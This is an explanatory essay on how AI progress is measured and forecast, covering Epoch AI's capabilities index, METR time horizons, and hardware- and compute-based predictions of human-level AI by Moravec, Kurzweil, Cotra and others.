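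Models that take several tests link those tests together. Suppose α is 0.1 for an easy test and a hard one. On the easy test, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B 20 points ahead in capability. On the hard test, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, which puts C 20 points ahead of B. C is therefore 40 points ahead of A, although they have no test in common. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

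Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles):

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope α | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

An ECI score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to them. In theory, ten points represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

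The index also shows the pattern that Kurzweil conceded for chess, in which exponential increases in computation produce linear gains in rating. Based on the average slope that Ho and colleagues estimated from Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in training computation adds about nine points on today's scale. At that rate, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 through computation alone would have taken about 150 times as much.

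In November 2026 Epoch AI changed its statistical method for calculating the ECI. The old method found the values that best fitted the test scores, while the new, Bayesian one calculates how probable each possible value is. Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty and to compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). For example, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra and 24 above GPT-5.

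### Timing tasks by human effort

METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit. METR collected software and research tasks that range from a few seconds of work to more than a working day, and had skilled people do many of them against the clock. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

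p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that the system can be relied on for two hours' work. A stricter success rate gives a shorter horizon, but METR found the same doubling time at 80% as at 50%.

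METR's March 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months from 2024. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The table projects both trends forward from that model's release and compares the results with METR's later measurements.

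| Model | Release | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.1 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The seven-month trend was too slow, and the faster trend predicted well. METR's revised set of tasks, published in January 2026, also supports a faster recent rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a doubling every 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161 days).

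When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The leading models have recently gained 14 points a year, which is equivalent to 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. This rate agrees with METR's partly because the conversion comes from comparing the two measures on the same models. Still, the same progress can look linear in index points and exponential in hours, so whether AI is improving "exponentially" depends partly on the unit.

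### Which tasks and models count

Unlike component counts on a chip, both AI measures depend on someone's choice of tasks. Epoch AI looks for tests that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues concede that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one test into two similar ones would double its weight, even if no model had changed. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only flattering results, so Epoch AI also runs tests itself and collects scores from independent rankings. METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear definition of success, which leaves out much of what employees do.

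Tests on other tasks can give different results. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. That is fast progress, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, still failed at about five projects in six. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of the projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. In the September data for Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 was only four points ahead of GPT-5.5, which was a point ahead of Opus 4.8. Models with similar scores on Epoch AI's index can therefore differ greatly in how much useful work they complete, and a model with a slightly higher score can complete less. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI systems also struggled to learn from experience in a complex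 board game.

Both trends track only the best models at each date. Epoch AI fits its lines only to models that set a record on release, and 13 have done so since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Fable 5 took the record on 9 June 2026, and none of the next 20 or so models in the data had beaten it by the end of August. A pause like this doesn't change the fitted line until another model sets a record. GPT-4 held the record even longer, for almost a year, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

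Analysts also choose where to split the trend line. Epoch AI separates reasoning from non-reasoning models and finds gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Ho and colleagues instead used a program to search for the break. The best fit put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But on artificial data with no acceleration, the same program falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR's results make a real acceleration likely, though its date and cause are less certain.

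Growth in the supply of hardware doesn't explain the acceleration. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, so this growth slowed while the index sped up. Total capacity is only a rough guide to how much of it developers use for one model, and reasoning models use more computation to answer each question. Even so, a forecast based only on the supply of chips would have predicted a slowdown in the index.

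### Whether the units keep their meaning

As models approach the top score on a test, the same small error in their scores corresponds to a wider range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on an online forum, illustrates this with the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In its simplified model, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4.

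A perfect score on a test sets no upper limit on a model's capability. On a test with a slope of 0.1, an expected score of 99% puts a model 46 points above the test's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 69 points above. Epoch AI's new method can't process a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces such scores with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index. Epoch AI limits the problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

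Adding harder tests extends the index but also introduces error. When almost every model fails a test, the data can't show exactly how difficult it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Each new result can also shift the scores of older models, because the method estimates all model scores and test difficulties together. Nobody can check the scale against an independent measure, as Nordhaus did with his linked series of computing speeds.

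METR's unit, an hour of human work, has the advantage of not changing when a new model comes out. But Nguyen and Fithian found that the step from short to medium-length tasks is easier for AI than a step of the same multiple among longer tasks. The seven-month trend would put the horizon at only about eight hours in December 2026. METR's tasks can show that this forecast was too low, but not by how much, because they can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

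### Forecasts with dates

The index has forecast fairly well, though over short periods. In a hindcast from September 2024, Ho and colleagues found that a straight line slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They had deliberately picked a difficult date, just as reasoning models arrived. They also extended their trend to October 2028, which gives a score of roughly 190 on today's scale. They convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

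Epoch AI's trend, fitted to data from 1 September 2026, provides a stricter test because it gives a predicted score and a 90% range for every week until January. For 9 November it predicted about 168, with a range of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range. GPT-6 Astra's 169 was above the central prediction but inside the range throughout the autumn. The change of method moved scores by about a point, so it is impossible to tell whether Fable 5.2 was just inside the range or just outside it. Bogaart and colleagues consider whether AI's contribution to AI research is speeding up progress, but they note that this is a single result.

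Bettors predicted the index more accurately than the straight trend line did. In April 2026, the Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 28% chance to a year-end record of 170 to 175 and a 45% chance to a higher one. The median forecast was about 174, which was the record in November, while Epoch AI's later trend line reaches only 170 by the end of December. The forecast had a specific measure, date and set of probabilities, but the judge could adjust the result if Epoch AI changed the scale.

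### Efficiency and capability at different rates

A developer can make an existing ability cheaper without adding a new one. GPT-5.6 Luna matched an older model's science score at 1/725 of the price, but its ECI on release in July 2026 was 156, six points below the record. In a model of AI research, Tadepalli separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computation on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

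Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates this share from time horizons. The calculation assumes that a system can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, and that the amount of work in longer tasks follows a power law:

human-only share ∝ h^(−k).

METR's timed tasks give k = 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon reduces the work that only people can do by 60% (1 − 2^(−1.31) ≈ 0.60). If that work was half of all research work, one doubling would reduce it to 20% of the total and a second would reduce it to 8%.

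| Quantity | Change per year |
| --- | --- |
| Efficiency on a fixed task | rises 2.5-fold |
| Time horizon, from all causes | rises 6.9-fold |
| Time horizon, from software alone | rises 2.4-fold |
| Human-only share, from software alone | falls 3.2-fold |

Removing human bottlenecks has a large effect in Tadepalli's model, despite the modest-looking difference between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold, because a project depends heavily on its slowest parts. Each doubling of total research effort produces about 1.07 doublings of efficiency and 3.45 doublings of the most that research could achieve with unlimited computation. In this model, AI progress can keep accelerating without more chips or researchers only if both figures exceed one. Both did in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the lower figure in 80%.

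The ranking is less certain than it appears from these numbers. If k is 0.52, Tadepalli's lowest plausible value, the human-only share falls only 1.6-fold a year, more slowly than efficiency rises. The efficiency rate also pools four estimates, one of which is only 9% a year. And if AI tends to fail at some short tasks, the assumption that length alone determines what it can do is wrong. But the two quantities clearly need to be measured separately, and a fall in the cost of an old test score doesn't measure progress on new tasks.

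### An ability that neither measure had dated

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had broken into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test, without human help and for about $1,000 each. The model analyzed security fixes that had not yet reached users, found ways to exploit the flaws they repaired, and built webpages that could read files from a visitor's computer. Such attacks used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the leading models, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The researchers could not reproduce the result against Chrome.

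Neither trend gives a date for an event like this. The index converts a model's score only into expected percentages on existing tests, and a single number per model can't explain why an attack works on Firefox but not on Chrome. A time horizon gives the chance of success on tasks like METR's, but breaking into a browser may be easier or harder for AI than those tasks. A forecaster could have estimated the chance of such an attack by a given date, but only by judging how hard it was for AI, which neither trend measures.

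## Predictions of human-level AI made from hardware trends

Long before anyone had an index or a time horizon to extend, forecasters dated human-level AI from hardware alone. They estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs, extended the price of computing until an affordable machine could do as many, and read off the year. If a given sum buys P operations per second today, the brain performs B, and the doubling time is T, the wait is

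T · log₂(B / P).

Suppose $1,000 bought 10⁸ operations per second in 1998 and a brain performs 10¹⁴. The computing power $1,000 buys would have to grow a millionfold, or double about 20 times, to match the brain. The table shows when that would happen and how the date changes if the brain estimate is a thousand times lower or higher.

| Brain estimate, operations per second | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
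| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹¹ | 2008 | 2013 | 2018 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2018 | 2028 | 2038 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2028 | 2043 | 2058 |

A thousandfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only 10 to 20 years, so a crude estimate matters less than one might expect. Changing the doubling time from one year to two moves the middle date by 20 years.

The predicted date depends just as much on the budget. By these numbers, $1 billion would have bought as much computing power as a brain has in 1998, but nobody would have known how to program it. The formula predicts only when the hardware will be affordable, so a forecaster has to add a separate assumption about when the software will be ready.

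### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and movement, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes

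1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. The estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that imitate what whole groups of neurons do.

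As a check, he estimated that the chess computer Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the computing power of a human brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But a tenth or a thousandth might have seemed just as plausible, so the check adds little support.

Moravec had made such estimates since the 1970s, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how they changed:

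| Period | Brain estimate | Machine | Expected date of the hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project costing billions of dollars | mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

The computing required per dollar rose a hundredfold between the last two rows, but the date hardly moved because the price of computing had fallen faster than Moravec expected. His account omits some bolder predictions. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he wrote in 1978 that brain-equivalent hardware would be cheap within ten years and that thinking machines would begin to appear then if software "kept pace". The wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a 1988 prediction of 2010.

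His later hardware forecast was good. Grace (2015) extended his 1997 price chart to 2015 and got about $1 for a billion floating-point operations per second. The actual price was about $3, a small error over 18 years. According to Kurzweil's figures, a Google computer of 2023 performed 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second per $1,000, so the hardware arrived in the 2020s, as the 1998 paper predicted.

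Moravec was partly right about how AI software would improve. He argued that AI advanced when researchers got faster machines, while his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. For example, a vision program running at a million instructions per second could follow a white line, and one running at 100 million could follow a road. Moravec also expected large computers to learn from huge training sets and pass the results to smaller machines, which is close to how AI companies now work.

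But a computer fast enough to run a mind is of little use if no one knows how to create that mind. In the 1980s, Moravec estimated that matching a whole brain would take 10¹³ operations per second. A university reached that speed in 2004 by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, but there was no human-level program to run on them.

### Kurzweil's predictions and their scores

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and predicted a cheap machine of that power by 2019. A forum post, *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, gives the price as $1,000, while the blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) uses $6,000. The blog post calls an Apple iMac Pro, which cost more than $10,000 and managed 11 trillion operations per second, about 1,000 times too slow. Graphics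 cards are a fairer test, but at the price of Nvidia's Titan X from 2016, $6,000 bought about 55 trillion 32-bit operations per second, still about 360 times too few. The hardware forecast failed mainly because price-performance did not keep doubling every year.

The book also contains many predictions about daily life, and several people have scored them. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (not the Armstrong who reviewed forecasting methods) asked volunteers to judge 172 predictions for 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports a later assessment. The science journalist John Rennie gives Kurzweil's own count in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010).

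| Year predicted | Judges | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 94% | 3% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | A second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's score of 94% includes 13 predictions that he called "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years. Without those, his score is 82%.

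Vague wording explains part of the gap. Kurzweil had written that displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. When a critic objected, he replied that such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. Rennie also pointed out that a forecast can be correct without being impressive. Kurzweil won praise for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but the French were already buying train tickets and sending messages on the Minitel network in the 1980s.

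Even a neutral judge has to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be used for long-distance travel, while local roads would remain mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, which makes a failed forecast look half right. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A percentage based on 172 statements is therefore much weaker evidence than one based on 172 independent forecasts.

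A reader of Armstrong's assessment noticed that Kurzweil's predictions were better for software, such as speech recognition and machine translation, than for hardware, which is usually assumed to be more predictable. Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware, including chips made of carbon nanotubes. However, speech recognition and machine translation became good only a few years before 2019, and he had expected phone translation to be in common use by 2009.

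None of these scores shows whether Kurzweil's main AI forecast is right. In 2005 he predicted human-level AI for 2029, based mostly on hardware and on a belief that the understanding needed for the software was also growing exponentially. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine will pass as human by then.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing power needed to run a brain-like program. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra instead estimated the computation needed to train one. Nobody knew this figure, so her report used several "biological anchors", or guesses based on living things. Some started from the brain's computing power and varied how long each training task would last, from seconds to years. The largest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, was an estimate of the computation performed by all animal brains during evolution. Training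 OpenAI's GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ FLOP.

Cotra then forecast effective compute from trends in the price of computing, spending on it, and software progress. Her median date for AI that would transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution was about 2050.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander found that Cotra's forecast had been close on prices and spending. But Cotra had expected software to become 30% more efficient a year, and Epoch AI's data suggested about 200%, or threefold. Effective compute had therefore grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

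A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude, so suppose that human-level AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP with the methods of 2020:

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| Cotra's, with threefold software progress | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| Epoch AI's | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

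Correcting the software rate alone accounts for nine of the ten years. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042, partly because she gave some weight to much larger training requirements.)

Her low rate came mainly from a study of six image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She lowered that figure because researchers can work directly on improving results on a narrow test, whereas nobody could yet train and measure a transformative AI. The argument was reasonable, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. She also said she had spent less time on software than on any other main part of the model.

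Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI agrees that the 2050 date may be more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. Ho cites Alexander for this, so the review does not independently confirm it. Ho's 80% range for software progress, 2- to 50-fold a year, is too wide to fix a new date. With computation growing 3.6-fold a year, that range would put the date in the table anywhere from 2025 to 2034. Because human-level AI does not yet exist, Alexander can check Cotra's inputs against data but can only compare her date with newer forecasts.

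Other critics object to the method as a whole rather than to one input. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that averaging several guesses helps only if the method of guessing has some connection to the answer. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms, and according to the post, there is no reason to think their nervous systems indicate how much computation AI needs. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one, a human brain learning tasks that last hours to days, barely changes the result. This reply supports the median, but it also suggests that the other anchors contributed little.

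In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a reader's objection that is harder to answer. Cotra guessed that AI algorithms were a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same ratio 20 years earlier or later, so they contained almost no information about the state of AI in 2020.

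### Spending, which a price curve leaves out

Moravec assumed that nobody would use a $20 million computer to produce one artificial person when millions of real people were available, so he expected AI research to wait until the hardware cost about $1,000. He did not apply to this argument his own point that a trained program can be copied. A company that sells the same model to millions of customers can afford a very expensive computer.

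Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That annual rate of almost $40 billion is about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. Over the same period, the performance per dollar of AI chips rose only about 3.4-fold at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending therefore accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in the computing Anthropic could buy, and a forecast that extended only the trend in performance per dollar would have missed most of that growth. Much of this computing, however, serves customers instead of training models.

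Cotra's hardware forecast held up in large part because it included spending. But spending can't keep growing at this rate for long, because another 90-fold rise would bring one company's spending to $3.6 trillion a year.

### Current dates

Recent forecasts rely much less on the brain:

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | Human-level AI | Hardware trends, assumed growth in understanding |
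| Shane Legg, November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | "Minimal AGI" | Personal judgement |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | mid-2028 | Full automation of coding | Time horizons and a model of AI research |
| Davidson's model with newer data | about 2030 | Full economic automation | Brain-based training requirement, effective compute |
| AI academics, 2023 survey | 2047 or 2116 | Machines outperform people | Expert opinion |

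Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the 65% estimate was provisional, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). It is close to his 2009 forecast of 2028, which he based on progress in neuroscience and AI, according to AI Impacts. His agreement with Kurzweil is weaker evidence than it looks, because both men had settled on the late 2020s by about 2000 using estimates of the brain's computing power, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

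The two survey dates in the table come from the same survey and differ because one question was about machines doing every task and the other was about machines replacing people in every occupation. Davidson's model, a successor to Cotra's, originally gave a date in the early 2040s. *Takeoff speeds update* raised the model's growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year, and added evidence that AI could already do a small share of AI research.

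Kokotajlo forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. This could happen well before AI matches people at everything else.

The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds a calculation much like Moravec's, but uses programming speed instead of brain size. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. If AI now makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, full automation is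 44 months away. Some of the evidence for the current speed-up comes from surveys of AI company employees, and METR's trial showed how badly programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

### Whether the hardware curve helped

A simple rival needs no data on computers. In 2013 Fallenstein and Mennen proposed a statistical model in which the median wait for a clear sign of human-level AI is about as long as the field has already existed. Counting from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, this rule gives a date for any year in which someone made a forecast:

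| Forecast | Its date | The simple rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1978 | 1988 | 2000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2020s | 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | 2054 |
| Cotra, 2020 | about 2050 | 2084 |

If human-level AI arrives around 2030, the rule is more accurate than Moravec's 1978 forecast and less accurate than the other three. If it arrives in 2060, the rule is also more accurate than Moravec's 1998 forecast and Kurzweil's. How we judge the hardware curve therefore still depends partly on whether current forecasts are roughly right.

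The brain-based method's record also depends on which forecasters are counted. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits the method with a surprisingly good record, citing Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg. But judging it only by its best-known successes would be choosing the evidence after the fact, because AI Impacts' list includes other forecasts based largely on hardware that have already failed. The statistician I. J. Good expected human-level AI in 1993, give or take a decade. The writer Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence before 2023, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading critic of Cotra's report, calculated in 1996 that a singularity would come in 2021.

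Early expert forecasts were not clearly worse than predictions made from hardware trends. According to Coefficient Giving, almost all participants in a 1972 survey expected human-level computing to take more than 20 years, and they were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The 50-year answer implied 2022, which is much closer to today's forecasts than the dates Moravec gave in the 1970s.

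The hardware trend was more useful as evidence against the view that hardware hardly mattered. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, guessed in *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to Kurzweil's 2005 book, that human-level AI would take many centuries or millennia. Yudkowsky commented that Moore's law could not predict when AI would arrive, but that not knowing how to build it was no evidence that it was far away. He was right that the trend could not supply a date by itself, but it did show that computing would become millions of times cheaper within a few decades. That was a better reason to expect rapid progress in AI this century than Aaronson had for expecting none.
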